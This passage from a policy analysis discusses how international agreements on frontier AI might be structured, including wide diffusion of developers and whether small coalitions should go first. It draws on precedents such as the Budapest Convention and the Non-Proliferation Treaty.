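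**Wide diffusion.** With developers in 15 states, there would be 105 pairs of states. Regulators could still license products sold in their own markets, but they could not approve training runs they did not know about. States could test open models on their own, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and most of the remaining work would be defensive. Every state would need laws and a contact point, since an attacker could operate from any of them.

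Few countries are ready for a universal rule. In the World Internet Conference survey of 24 countries, fewer than 30% had stable arrangements in the category covering data governance, supply chains and open-source AI. Without funding and training, many states would sign a universal rule but not implement it.

More than one of these cases can apply at once. The best public models come from one host state, developers a few months behind are based in two, and abilities that were new a year ago have spread widely. Belfield expected in 2024 that the largest training runs could require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. If he is right, the frontier may stay concentrated while older but still dangerous abilities keep spreading. Governments would then need an agreement among a small group of states for the newest models and universal rules for older ones.

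### Whether small groups should go first

Kerry and colleagues want coalitions to start with a core group and gradually add members. A small group can agree faster, and speed matters more for AI than for most subjects. Leicht points out that governments' views of AI will change several times during a long negotiation. The EU's AI Act began as technical consumer regulation and almost failed when political leaders came to see AI as a matter of economic policy. A universal treaty on frontier models would have to survive similar changes in many more governments.

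The objection is that states resist rules they did not write. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which European states negotiated with the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa, opened for signature in 2001. India stayed out, partly because it had no role in the drafting. Russia also refused to join and campaigned instead for a UN treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. China's new AI organisation could host a similar alternative.

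But the Budapest Convention grew to more than 75 parties, many of them far from Europe. Waiting for Russia and India would have left those countries without a common procedure for obtaining electronic evidence for two decades. So the better argument is for small groups to act first on limits and inspections, provided they already include the states whose restraint matters, and for incident warnings to include everyone from the start.

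A small group can also make itself easier to join by letting new members vote on technical thresholds and by defining duties according to what a state hosts, without naming countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, reserved nuclear-weapon status for states that had tested a device before 1967. India called the treaty discriminatory and never joined.

The best time to bring in future host states is before they have a frontier developer, when they give up almost nothing by promising to license and inspect one. The promise might not last, since a government would have a new reason to leave the agreement if a leading developer later emerged in its country. But to leave, it would have to break a rule it had helped to write and risk losing the chips or market access that came with membership.
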